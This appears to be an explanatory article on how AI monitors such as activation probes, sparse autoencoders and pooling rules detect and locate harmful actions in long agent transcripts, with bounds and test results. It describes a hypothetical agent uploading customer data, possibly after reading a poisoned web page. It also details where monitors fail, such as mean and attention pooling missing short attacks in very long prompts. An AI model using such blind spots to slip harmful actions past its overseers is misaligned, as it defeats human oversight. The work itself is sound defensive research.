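# What AI monitors can locate from compressed activations and long transcripts

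## What a monitor sees and what it means to locate something

An AI monitor is a program or model that inspects the internal activity or written record of another AI system and reports what it finds. Developers of large language models use monitors to catch misuse by customers and harmful actions by agents, which are models that run in a loop and use tools such as a web browser or code interpreter. Detection means establishing that something is present in a text or model, and localisation means establishing which word, message, step or layer it is in. A monitor can detect something without locating it because it usually works from an average, score or summary rather than the full record, and these can show that something happened without showing where.

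Suppose a coding agent works overnight on a company's software and leaves a record of a million tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models read and write. The record contains one harmful tool call, in which the agent uploads a file of customer data to an outside address. The monitor returns only the word "flagged".

Records of this length are now common. *Classifier Context Rot*, a study of language models as monitors, reports that coding-agent transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) allowed their agents up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt at a hacking exercise. One-word verdicts are also common. The monitors in *Classifier Context Rot* had to begin their answers with "true" or "false", and they missed dangerous actions more often as the transcripts grew longer.

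Even if the flag is correct, the reviewer does not know which call triggered it, how many such calls there were, or whether the upload went through. She also does not know whether the user asked for the upload, the agent read a web page with hidden instructions, or the agent came up with the idea unprompted. She cannot tell a correct flag from a false alarm about a harmless security test elsewhere in the run. A million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. With a message number, she could settle most of these questions in minutes. Dubois and colleagues advise that reading about five turns either side of a moment of interest can help more than reading the whole transcript.

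*StepSafe* (2026), a paper on monitors that intervene while an agent is running, raises the same problem about training data. A label on a whole run doesn't identify which step called for intervention or which earlier evidence would have justified it, so training on such labels doesn't directly teach a monitor to locate either one.

### The transcript and the activations

A monitor can look at two kinds of record, transcripts and activations. A transcript contains the user's messages, the model's replies and reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long.

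The inner record consists of activations. Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a vector of a few thousand numbers, called the activation at that layer and token. The activations from a whole run therefore form a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other.

The vectors in one token's column of the grid are closely related, because each layer adds to what the layer below left behind. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update at layer $\ell$ (leaving out a rescaling step) as

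$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention term has gone in. The attention part copies and combines information across token positions. The MLP part (a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately.

The attention term makes information harder to locate than it appears from the grid. By the middle layers, the vector at token 700,000 can hold information that attention copied from token 500,000. A monitor that finds "customer data" in that vector has located where the information is now, but the text that introduced it may be elsewhere.

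A feature is a property that activations represent, often as a direction in the space of possible vectors. (The definition in Barez and colleagues is stricter: the structure must also have a causal effect on behaviour. The looser sense is more useful here, since whether a feature has such an effect is one of the things in dispute.) Researchers commonly look for features with two tools:

- A probe is a small classifier that they train on a model's activations, with examples that people or other models have labelled. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives one score per token.
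- A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each activation as a short list of the few that are active.

Either way, the output is one result per token, but most users want one for the whole text. Pooling combines the vectors or scores of many tokens into one, for instance by taking their mean or maximum.

A monitor can detect harmful text fairly well without locating the harm. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes probes on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, that classify text as harmful or harmless. The probes have less than 0.2% as many parameters as the model, and they reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful texts caught). The scores would be the same whether the probes had picked up the harmful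 sentence or the general tone of the text, and the paper leaves tracing by layer and token to future work.

### Present, readable, causal

Three questions about a feature are easy to confuse: whether it is present, where an observer can read it, and which place caused the behaviour. In the overnight run, the transcript as a whole may contain an attempt to leak data. A probe may be able to read the attempt at the tool call and at hundreds of tokens after it, because attention carries the information forward. The cause may be a web page that the agent opened 200,000 tokens earlier.

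*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network in which a probe can read a value from a unit that has no effect on the output. The network takes three whole numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and has three hidden units, which hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers $i+j$ perfectly, but overwriting that unit with 100 leaves the output at 9 because the unit's weight is zero.

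Researchers don't know in advance what a real network's weights do, so they find the causal place by intervening. The usual method is activation patching. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy the activation at one token and layer from the first run into the second, let the second run continue, and see whether its output moves towards that of the first. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) uses both patching and probing on a 12-layer vision transformer that counts objects in simple images. The model has a token for each region of the image, plus a summary token from which it forms its prediction. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the object tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens didn't change the output. In the middle layers, a probe read the count poorly from the same tokens, but patching them could change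 the answer from one object to two.

The first result follows partly from the architecture. After the last attention step, no other patch can pass information to the summary token, so whatever those patches contain can have no effect. The middle-layer result is harder to explain and worse for a monitor, because searching for the place where a probe reads best would have missed the place that mattered. However, the evidence comes from one small model on synthetic images, and the patching covered only 20 image pairs.

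The closest test in a language model, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), examines which features matter at a fixed position. It uses an SAE to split what a truth probe reads from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. It then ranks the features in two ways, by how closely each aligns with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to it. The tops of the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that were high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, against 6% for features that were high only on the probe list and 1% for random ones. The gap was narrower over five repetitions with sets of 23 features (10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%), but the order was the same. These results show that a probe can work well while relying largely on features the model hardly uses. Every activation came from the last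 token of the prompt at layer 20, so the experiment doesn't test which token or layer was responsible.

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) lists the disconnect between a probe and the model it reads as a main limitation of the method. A monitor's high score at a token is therefore evidence that a property is readable there, but a claim about cause also needs an intervention.

### Which place to name

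"Where" also depends on granularity, the size of the unit being located. The table below assumes the overnight run had 2,000 steps of about 500 tokens each, and the model had 32 layers with 32 attention heads each.

| Unit | What it is | Number in the run | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A word or piece of a word | 1,000,000 | A reviewer who wants the exact words within a message |
| Segment | Any contiguous stretch that a monitor scores as a unit | 100, at 10,000 tokens each | A reviewer, if the stretch is short enough to read |
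| Turn | One uninterrupted message by the user or the assistant | About 2,000 | A reviewer |
| Agent step | One action together with its result | 2,000 | A reviewer, or a system that blocks actions |
| Layer | One level of the network | 32 | A researcher deciding where to put a probe |
| Component | One attention head or MLP block | 1,056 | A researcher explaining or editing the model |

A human reviewer mostly needs to know which turn or step to look at, because she can open it, read it and judge it. Software for reading transcripts already works this way. In Inspect Scout, a tool from Meridian Labs, each result comes with an explanation and clickable references to the relevant messages. A location such as "layer 19" doesn't identify any text she can read. An exact token is often more specific than she needs, because the word "upload" means little without the command around it.

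Layers and components matter to people who study or modify the model, but it is still hard to give a causal account of a long run at that level. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for tracing a computation explain how the model produced a single token. A leak that takes forty steps to prepare involves many tokens, so explaining one of them would not explain the whole leak.

Even at the level of steps, the right answer depends on the definition. Suppose the agent reads the poisoned web page at step 1,200, packs the customer files into an archive at step 1,450 and uploads them at step 1,451. *PASTABench* (2026), a test set for agent monitors, labels two moments separately: the earliest round with a clear and specific sign of risk, and the first round in which harm happens or becomes unavoidable. The harm label would fall on the upload, while the risk label could fall on the web page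 or the archive, depending on how clear a sign has to be. *DreamGuard* (2026), a monitor that checks actions before they run, uses a single "first hazard step", the earliest proposed action that would cause concrete harm if carried out, which is again the upload. A monitor that named step 1,200 would be wrong under *DreamGuard*'s definition but may well be right under *PASTABench*'s risk label, so a figure for localisation accuracy means little unless the reader knows which moment the labels mark.

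Sometimes the record does not show clearly which step was hazardous. When the annotators for *DreamGuard* could not reliably identify the hazard step, they kept the label for the whole run but left the run out of the timing scores. That is sensible, but the timing scores therefore cover only runs in which the hazard step was clear enough to label.

### Why monitors compress

Storing every activation would avoid losing location to compression, but it would take far more space than storing the text. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes 8,192 bytes at one layer, so a run of a million tokens takes about 8.2 GB at one layer and 262 GB across all 32. A thousand such runs would take about 262 TB. The text of one run, at around four bytes per token, takes about 4 MB.

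Google DeepMind ran into this problem when it built probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that activations for long inputs, up to a million tokens each, did not fit in the accelerator chips' memory even when only one layer was used per input. Moving the data in and out of memory made training 22 times as expensive as training on short inputs.

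A probe that runs while the model is working can score each token and then discard its activation vector. A million scores at 2 bytes each take up 2 MB, so saving storage is a poor reason to reduce the scores to a single number. However, someone must choose the probe beforehand, because no one can run a different probe on vectors that have been discarded.

Transcripts are cheap to store, but Kramár and colleagues estimate that having a second model of similar ability read all of them could double the cost of running the monitored model. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. They ended up using both, and the language model read only the inputs on which the probe was unsure, about 8% of the total.

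Interpreting an SAE's output also takes effort. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that an SAE, which works on one token at a time, yields thousands to millions of feature activations even for short transcripts. If 50 features are active per token, the overnight run's million tokens yield 50 million activations.

In practice, a monitor gets a compressed view, meaning any smaller substitute for the full record. Pooled scores reduce a probe's output over many tokens to one number. Averaged activations merge the vectors of a turn or a document into one vector, which an SAE or a probe can read. Verbal descriptions turn an internal state into a sentence or two. Transcript summaries condense a long run into a page, sometimes with references to the original messages.

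## How much a summary can keep about position

Pooled scores, averaged activations and written summaries are all derived from the full record, and a reader who has only one of them is limited to the information it retains. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that no processing of a summary can add information about the record if the reader has no other access to it. A better model may get more out of the summary, but it can't recover a step number if the summary holds no information about it.

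The limits below don't apply to a reviewer who can also check the company's network logs, because those logs give her a second source of information about the upload.

### Counting the possible summaries

The inequality gives no number by itself, but a short counting argument does. Suppose one event happened, equally likely at any of $T$ places, and the summary has $b$ bits. The summary can then take at most $2^b$ different values. For each value the reader has one best guess, so over all possible summaries she can name at most $2^b$ different places. The event is at one of those places with probability at most $2^b/T$, and therefore

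$$P(\text{correct place}) \le \frac{2^b}{T}.$$

Adding randomness to the compression doesn't help. Let $C_{x,y}$ be the chance that an event at place $x$ leads to summary $y$. A reader who sees $y$ does best to name the place with the largest $C_{x,y}$, so her overall chance of success is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_y \max_x C_{x,y}.$$

Each maximum is at most 1 and there are at most $2^b$ summaries, so the sum has the same bound. The sum comes from computer security, where Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, use it to measure how much a program's output reveals about a secret. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025) derives its two extremes, which are 1 if the output reveals nothing and $N$ if it identifies each of $N$ secrets exactly.

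In a conversation of 1,000 turns, a one-bit flag gives the reader at most a 2 in 1,000 chance of identifying the turn where an event happened. Reaching that maximum requires a flag designed for location, such as one that shows which half of the conversation contains the event, so that she guesses among 500 turns. An ordinary flag records only that the event happened, which leaves her chance at 1 in 1,000. Eight bits allow at most 256 in 1,000, or 25.6%, and ten bits are enough for certainty because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Identifying one of the overnight run's 2,000 steps takes 11 bits, and identifying one of its million tokens takes 20.

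So three bytes could locate a single event to the exact token. Most compressed views are much larger than that, and when they lose the location, it is usually because their bits record something else.

Real events aren't equally likely at every turn, and a reviewer may accept a near miss, but the bound extends to both cases. Alvim and colleagues draw on a theorem that a summary of $b$ bits can multiply the reader's expected success by at most $2^b$, whatever she believed beforehand and however she scores a partly correct guess. If half of all harmful actions come in the last turn, she can be right half the time with no summary. Suppose instead that it is enough to name a turn within five of the right one, which is a reasonable standard since Dubois and colleagues advise reading about that far on either side. A blind guess then succeeds up to 1.1% of the time, and a one-bit flag raises this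 to at most 2.2%. Seven bits can be enough to guarantee success, because 91 windows of 11 turns cover the whole conversation.

A chance can grow by a huge factor and still be too small to be useful. Alvim and colleagues give the example of a chance that rises from $2^{-1000}$ to $2^{-700}$. The one-bit flag has the same problem on a smaller scale, since no reviewer would notice a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

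### Order inside an average

Suppose a probe gives four turns the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2. The mean is 0.35 and the maximum is 0.9. If the 0.9 moves to the first turn, the mean is still 0.35 and the maximum is still 0.9, because neither a sum nor a largest value depends on the order of its inputs. *Deep Sets* (2017) calls this property permutation invariance and defines it as

$$f(\{x_1,\dots,x_M\}) = f(\{x_{\pi(1)},\dots,x_{\pi(M)}\})$$

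for every reordering $\pi$. *Janossy Pooling* (2018) treats pooling in general as a function of this kind, and lists the maximum, minimum, sum and average as the usual ones.

A plain mean or maximum does not record the order of the scores. If the scores themselves carry no information about their positions, a reader given the mean of 1,000 scores has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the right position, however precisely the monitor stores the mean. This is true even at 16 bits, which is enough to distinguish all 1,000 positions, so the counting bound would permit certainty.

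*Deep Sets* also argues that, roughly, every permutation-invariant function has the form $\rho\left(\sum_x \phi(x)\right)$, where $\phi$ transforms each item before the sum and $\rho$ processes the total. Such a function can still keep location if each item includes its position. Let $s_t$ be 1 at a turn where the event occurs and 0 elsewhere. With one event, the sum $\sum_t t\,s_t$ is its turn number. With two events, at turns 200 and 900, the sum divided by the count gives 550, which is neither event's turn number.

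Activations already carry some information about position without anyone adding it. Shuffling a finished set of vectors doesn't change their average, but shuffling the text and running the model again can change the vectors. This is because transformers take account of word order, and attention copies information forward from earlier tokens. If the agent had uploaded the customer files at step 3 instead of step 1,451, the vectors at hundreds of steps in between could be different, and so could the average.

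In an idealised case, an average of the activations would reveal exactly where an upload happened. Suppose every vector after the upload carries an equally strong trace, something like "customer data has left the company", and no vector before it does. If the average has 75% of the full trace strength, the upload happened a quarter of the way through the run. Real traces are unlikely to be this regular. They may fade, or grow stronger when the agent mentions the upload again, and a weak trace in many vectors could give the same average as a strong trace in a few. An average of real activations may therefore contain information about location even though averaging is permutation invariant, but a probe may not be able to read it. Finding out how much of this information remains requires an experiment on the model in question.

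### Whether the question comes before the compression

Eleven bits can record which of 2,000 steps contained the upload, but only if someone knew to look for uploads while the full record still existed. A month later, the developer might learn that a certain website was hostile and ask whether the agent had one of its pages open at step 1,200, a question nobody had in mind when they compressed the run.

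Computer scientists study this situation as the INDEX problem. In Roughgarden's *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), Alice has a string of $n$ bits and Bob has a number $i$ between 1 and $n$. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing $i$, and he must work out the $i$-th bit of her string. Alice represents the compression procedure and Bob the later reader. If Bob could speak first, the problem would be trivial, because he could send $i$ in about $\log_2 n$ bits and Alice could reply with the answer.

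Since Bob can't tell Alice in advance which place in her string he will need to look up, she has to send a message about as long as the string. This is easy to prove if Bob must never be wrong. There are $2^n$ possible strings of $n$ bits, so with fewer than $n$ bits Alice must send the same message for two different strings. If Bob looks up a place where those two strings differ, he gets the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them.

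Allowing Bob some mistakes doesn't change the picture much. Roughgarden's proof starts from a message of at most about $n/10$ bits:

- Each message fixes Bob's answers to all $n$ questions, so he has at most $2^{n/10}$ possible answer sheets.
- An answer sheet is more than three-quarters right only for strings that differ from it in fewer than $n/4$ places. Once $n$ reaches about 300, the strings this close to any of the sheets make up at most half of all strings.
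- For the other half Bob gets at least a quarter of the questions wrong, so his error rate on a random string and a random question is at least 1 in 8.

Tossing coins does not help Alice and Bob either, because a randomised scheme is a mixture of fixed schemes, each of which has this error rate.

If Bob is to be right with probability $p$ about any bit he chooses, Alice must send at least $(1-H(p))\,n$ bits, where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata* proves this bound for ordinary bits before turning to quantum ones, and shows that some encodings come very close to it. The intuition, given in *Quantum Proofs for Classical Theorems* (2009), is that a message that lets Bob predict a bit with probability $p$ cuts his uncertainty about it from 1 bit to $H(p)$, and these reductions add up if the bits are independent. For 1,000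 turns, 90% accuracy takes at least 531 bits and 99% takes at least 919.

These figures apply when any pattern of yes and no across the turns is possible. If the agent could have opened the page only once, ten bits would again be enough to answer every later question about it.

Storing the answer to a foreseen question at every step takes little space. One yes/no answer for each of 2,000 steps takes 250 bytes, so the answers to a thousand different questions take 250 kB. The developer still needs the text to answer questions that nobody foresaw.

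The same argument limits any system that reads a long record once and keeps a memory of fixed size. *Space Complexity Dichotomies for Subgraph Finding Problems in the Streaming Model* (2026) applies it to algorithms that process a stream of data. If the stream is split in two, the contents of memory at the split are a message like Alice's. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) applies it to recurrent language models, which carry one running state from token to token. To look up any of $N$ positions, such a model needs a state of at least $N/p$ numbers, where $p$ is now the number of bits in each. With 16-bit numbers and a million positions, that is at least 62,500 numbers.

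*Repeat After Me* (2024) has a similar result for copying. A state space model, a related design with a fixed-size state, can't copy a text unless the size of its state grows in proportion to the text's length. A small transformer can copy very long texts because it can attend back to the earlier tokens. A monitor that reads an agent's run once and carries forward a page of notes is closer to the recurrent model, even if a transformer writes the notes.

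### Overlapping pools

One pooled answer can't show where an event was, but several can if each covers a different set of places. The idea goes back to Robert Dorfman, who proposed in 1943 that laboratories mix soldiers' blood samples to screen for syphilis with far fewer tests. *Group Testing* (2019), a survey of the field he founded, describes the field's central problem as finding a few positive items among many with as few pooled tests as possible.

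If exactly one of eight transcript segments contains an event, three yes-or-no tests can locate it. The segments are numbered from 0 to 7 in binary, and each test checks whether a pool of segments contains the event. The first pool contains the segments whose first binary digit is 1 (4, 5, 6 and 7), the second those whose middle digit is 1 (2, 3, 6 and 7), and the third those whose last digit is 1 (1, 3, 5 and 7). If the event is in segment 5, the answers are yes, no, yes. Reading yes as 1 and no as 0 gives 101, which is 5 in binary.

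For 1,024 segments, the same design takes ten pools of 512 segments each, and the ten answers give the segment number in binary. If all ten are "no", the event is either in segment 0 or absent, and one more test on the whole record shows which. No design can always succeed with nine answers, because the counting bound limits the chance of success to 512 in 1,024.

The maximum is a natural way to combine scores here because it passes a threshold exactly when some segment in the pool does. None of the ten maxima depends on the order of segments within its pool, so the location comes from knowing which segments went into which pool. Averages can also work, but only if the event is strong enough to show up in the mean of 512 segments, and short signals often aren't.

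*Non-adaptive Group Testing* (2012) defines non-adaptive tests as those whose items are chosen without using the results of the other tests. This suits a compressed view, because the monitor's developers can fix the pools before the run, keep ten numbers and discard the rest. Repeatedly halving the record also takes ten tests, but it requires access to the record after each result. Overlapping pools suit scores and activations better than they suit a language model that has to follow the events, because a pool of every second segment is hard to read.

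Two events break the binary design. If segments 5 (101) and 2 (010) are both positive, all three pools answer "yes", and the result reads as 7. Other designs handle this with more tests. According to *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (2018), finding $k$ positives among $T$ items with error-free tests takes about

$$k\log_2\frac{T}{k}$$

tests, provided $k$ is no larger than roughly the cube root of $T$. For 1,024 segments this comes to 32 tests for four positives and 67 for ten. The formula describes what happens as the numbers grow large, so it is only a rough guide at this size. It holds whether or not later tests can depend on earlier results, but without that freedom the only methods then known to reach it took an impractical amount of computation. *Non-adaptive Group Testing* describes fast methods that come near the optimum.

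Wrong answers are a more serious problem for a monitor, because its classifier will give some. If each of ten answers is right 95% of the time, independently, all ten are right only 60% of the time, and an error in the first digit moves the reported location by 512 segments. Taking the majority of three answers for each digit raises the 60% to 93% but requires 30 answers. The extra answers have to come from different pools, because rerunning the same probe on the same pool repeats any mistake.

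Much of the theory of noisy group testing assumes that results flip at random. A probe's errors tend to depend on the content, so repeating tests probably helps less than the theory predicts. For example, a harmless security test may trigger the probe in every pool that contains it. Even with random errors, *Exact Thresholds for Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing* (2024) leaves open whether fast methods can match the theoretical minimum number of tests. A reviewer may not need perfect results, since someone who receives five candidate segments can read them all and dismiss the wrong ones. *Group Testing* also covers approximate recovery, which tolerates a few wrongly classified items.

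### How much one vector can hold

A single activation vector has room for far more information than any of these schemes needs. In Llama-3.1-8B, its 4,096 numbers take up 65,536 bits. The model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256, so a token carries at most about 17 bits, and one vector could hold at most roughly 3,860 tokens of text.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this room a language model can use. They kept the model's weights fixed and put one adjustable vector in front of each text, where the model would normally receive the embedding of the text's first token. For each text, they adjusted a separate vector by gradient descent, for up to 5,000 steps, to make the model better at predicting each next token. They counted a text as recovered if the model predicted more than 99% of its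 tokens correctly, given the vector and the true preceding tokens.

Llama-3.1-8B passed this test on texts of up to 1,568 tokens. The model can predict some English text without the vector, so Kuratov and colleagues also counted how many more tokens it predicted correctly with the vector than without it. The average gain was about 1,094 tokens, or 28% of the ceiling. The model also recovered sequences of random words up to 792 tokens long, which it could hardly have guessed.

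Kuratov and colleagues searched for a vector from which the model could regenerate the text. An average of activations has as many bits as such a vector, but averaging follows a fixed rule that does nothing to make the words or their order recoverable.

Averaging can introduce errors even when each vector holds the entire text. Kuratov and colleagues repeated the search on the same 64-token text from different starting points and got widely scattered vectors, each of which reproduced the text perfectly. They then tested points on the straight lines between pairs of these vectors. Each point is a weighted average of the pair, yet every line they examined had points at which the model made errors.

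The packed vectors also don't save storage space. If each held 1,568 tokens, the overnight run would need about 640 of them, which would take up 5.2 MB, more than the text itself. With larger models and longer texts, each search took 10 to 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, so packing the whole run would take 100 to 200 hours.

A fairer comparison for a monitor is an encoder, a network trained to compress any new text in one pass. Kuratov and colleagues put the usual limit for encoders at about ten tokens per vector for lossless compression. A mean over one 500-token step of the overnight run combines fifty times as many tokens in one vector, without any training to keep them recoverable.

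## Combining token scores so that a short signal survives a long text

A probe that reads the overnight run produces a million token scores. A pooling rule combines them into one number, which the monitor compares with its alarm threshold. Under some rules a 50-token upload command barely changes that number, and under others almost any run sets off an alarm if it is long enough. Only some rules let the monitor keep a position in the run along with the number.

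### Seven pooling rules

Let $x_t$ be the activation at token $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens, and let $s_t=\theta^\top x_t$ be the score a linear probe with weights $\theta$ gives it. For attention and MultiMax probes, the table also uses $y_t$, the activation after a small network has transformed it, and the learned vectors $q$ and $v$. These probes usually have several heads, each with its own learned vectors, and add up the heads' results. The definitions come from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) and from Kramár and colleagues.

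| Rule | Score for the whole text | What the monitor can keep about position |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$ | Nothing |
| Last token | $s_T$ | Nothing, except what attention has copied into the last activation |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | The number of the top-scoring token |
| Moving average | $\max_t E_t$, where $E_t=\alpha s_t+(1-\alpha)E_{t-1}$ and $E_0=0$ | The end of a high-scoring run, to within a few tokens |
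| Rolling mean | $\max_i \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=0}^{w-1}s_{i+j}$ | A stretch of $w$ tokens |
| Attention (one head) | $\sum_t a_t\,v^\top y_t$, where $a_t=e^{q^\top y_t}/\sum_j e^{q^\top y_j}$ | Nothing in the score itself, but each token has a weight |
| MultiMax | $\sum_h \max_t v_h^\top y_t$ | One token number per head |

The pooled score alone doesn't give the position under any of these rules. But with the maximum, the moving average, the rolling mean and MultiMax, the monitor finds the position of the highest value while computing the score, and can store both. The mean doesn't select a position, so there is none to store.

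For a linear probe, averaging the activations and scoring the average gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. But scoring first also produces per-token scores that can be saved. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every token before averaging, so the scores can be drawn as a heat map over the text.

With the maximum, the result depends on whether tokens are scored before or after pooling. Max pooling of activations usually means taking the largest value across tokens for each number in the vector separately, as *The Hidden States Cookbook* (2026) defines it. If activations have 4,096 numbers, the result can combine values from as many as 4,096 different tokens, so it may not correspond to any single token. The table's version scores the tokens first and keeps only the highest-scoring one.

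The moving average and the rolling mean are both highest when several high scores come in a row. Kramár and colleagues use $\alpha=0.5$ for the moving average, which gives the latest five tokens 97% of the weight. If ordinary tokens score -1 and then a run of tokens scores +4, the moving average rises from -1 to 1.5, 2.75 and 3.375 over the first three high tokens. A rolling mean over 10 tokens responds more slowly. It rises to only -0.5 after one high token and reaches 0 after two. With the 40-token window that McKenzie and colleagues use, the mean reaches 0 only after eight high tokens.

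Attention weights alone can mislead readers about where a score came from, because each token contributes its weight $a_t$ multiplied by its value $v^\top y_t$, and the two can peak on different words. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the word "jammer" had a high value, but the largest weights fell on "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the text as low-stakes. To record where an attention score came from, a monitor should store the products. The top-scoring token, under this or any other rule, may still not mark the right place in the text.

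### How averages lose a short signal

Suppose 200 tokens score +4 and all the others score -1. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the mean is

$$\frac{200\times 4-800}{1{,}000}=0.0,$$

and in a text of 1,000,000 tokens it is

$$\frac{200\times 4-999{,}800}{1{,}000{,}000}=-0.999.$$

A text without the passage would score -1. With a threshold of -0.5, the monitor works well at 1,000 tokens but would miss the same passage in the longer text.

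Attention pooling can give important tokens more weight, but the weights have to add up to 1. Suppose one token has a weight of $e^8$ (about 2,981) before normalisation and every other token has a weight of 1. That token gets 75% of the total weight among 1,000 others, but only 0.3% among 1,000,000. To get half the total among $N$ ordinary tokens, its attention score $q^\top y_t$ must exceed theirs by $\ln N$, which is 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million. Training on short texts does little to produce a score gap of 13.8, because a much smaller gap is enough to classify them correctly.

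Longer signals do better. If 200 tokens each have a weight of $e^8$, together they hold 37% of the total in a million-token text.

McKenzie and colleagues also tested a "softmax" probe, which averages the token scores with weights proportional to $e^{s_t/\phi}$. The temperature $\phi$ sets how sharply the weights favour high scores. The pooled score is almost the maximum when $\phi$ is near 0 and almost the mean when $\phi$ is very high. They set $\phi=5$, which gives a token scoring +4 only 2.7 times the weight of a token scoring -1. In the example above, the pooled score would be about 1.0 at 1,000 tokens and -0.997 at 1,000,000, so at the longer length this probe has nearly the same problem as the mean.

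When an attention probe runs alongside the model, the dilution happens gradually. Kramár and colleagues show that each head needs to store only two numbers, its current average $A_n$ and the logarithm of the total weight $Z_n$ so far. When the next token arrives, the average becomes

$$A_{n+1}=A_n+\beta_{n+1}\,(v^\top y_{n+1}-A_n),\qquad \beta_{n+1}=\frac{e^{q^\top y_{n+1}}}{Z_{n+1}}.$$

If the token with weight $e^8$ comes after 1,000 ordinary tokens, it has 75% of the total weight at that point and 0.3% by the end of the run. A monitor that checks the running score at every step could raise an alarm when the token appears, and the timing of the alarm would show roughly where the signal was. If the same token comes at the end of the run, its share is never more than 0.3%.

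### How a maximum collects false alarms

The maximum has no dilution problem, because a token that scores +4 still scores +4 however much text surrounds it. But every added token is another chance for a harmless one to score highly. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold by accident, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a million tokens is

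$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-1}\approx 63\%.$$

If the false-alarm rate is one in a million per token, the chance of at least one false alarm in a text of 1,000 tokens is 0.1%. To keep that chance to 1% over a run of a million tokens, the rate per token would have to be about one in 100 million.

Real token scores are not independent. A file that discusses password cracking may raise the scores of hundreds of neighbouring tokens, so false positives arrive in clusters. The same number of false positives then falls in fewer texts, so the chance that any one text contains a false positive is below 63%, though it still grows with the text's length.

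The maximum score grows slowly with text length if the scores have thin tails. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million is about 4.9. So taking the maximum can work on long texts if the threshold is high enough, but a threshold chosen on short texts will probably be too low.

### The test on Gemini with prompts of 900,000 tokens

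Kramár and colleagues tested several pooling rules for their cyberattack probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using activations from a layer halfway through the model. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 texts, nearly all short, and also used short texts to choose each probe's threshold. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on the validation texts.

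They built the long test prompts from short ones. For the harmless set, they took coding requests from users, asked Gemini to recall several related GitHub repositories, kept those with permissive licences, and placed the code before or after the request. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built the harmful set similarly, but put a harmful request at the start of the code, at the end, or just before the last repository.

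The table compares short and long prompts. The short harmless prompts are coding requests too, so the false-alarm columns are roughly comparable.

| Monitor | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
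| MultiMax in training and use | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Rolling-window attention (the selected probe) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long texts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The mean and attention probes missed almost all the long attacks, as the dilution calculation predicts. The attention probe raised no false alarms on long contexts and missed 87.88% of the attacks, although Kramár and colleagues write at one point that it over-triggers there. Some of this failure may come from the thresholds. Both probes raised very few false alarms on long prompts, so lower thresholds for long texts would have caught more attacks, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

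MultiMax had the opposite problem. It missed fewer long attacks than short ones, which would make sense if the extra code raises the maximum score whatever the request is. But its false-alarm rate rose from 0.3% on short harmless prompts to 7.76% on long ones. If the short prompts were 10,000 tokens long and each stretch of that length had an independent 0.3% chance of a false alarm, the rate at 900,000 tokens would have been about 24%, and higher if the prompts were shorter. The lower observed rate is consistent with false positives clustering, although the code may also have differed from the requests in how suspicious it looked.

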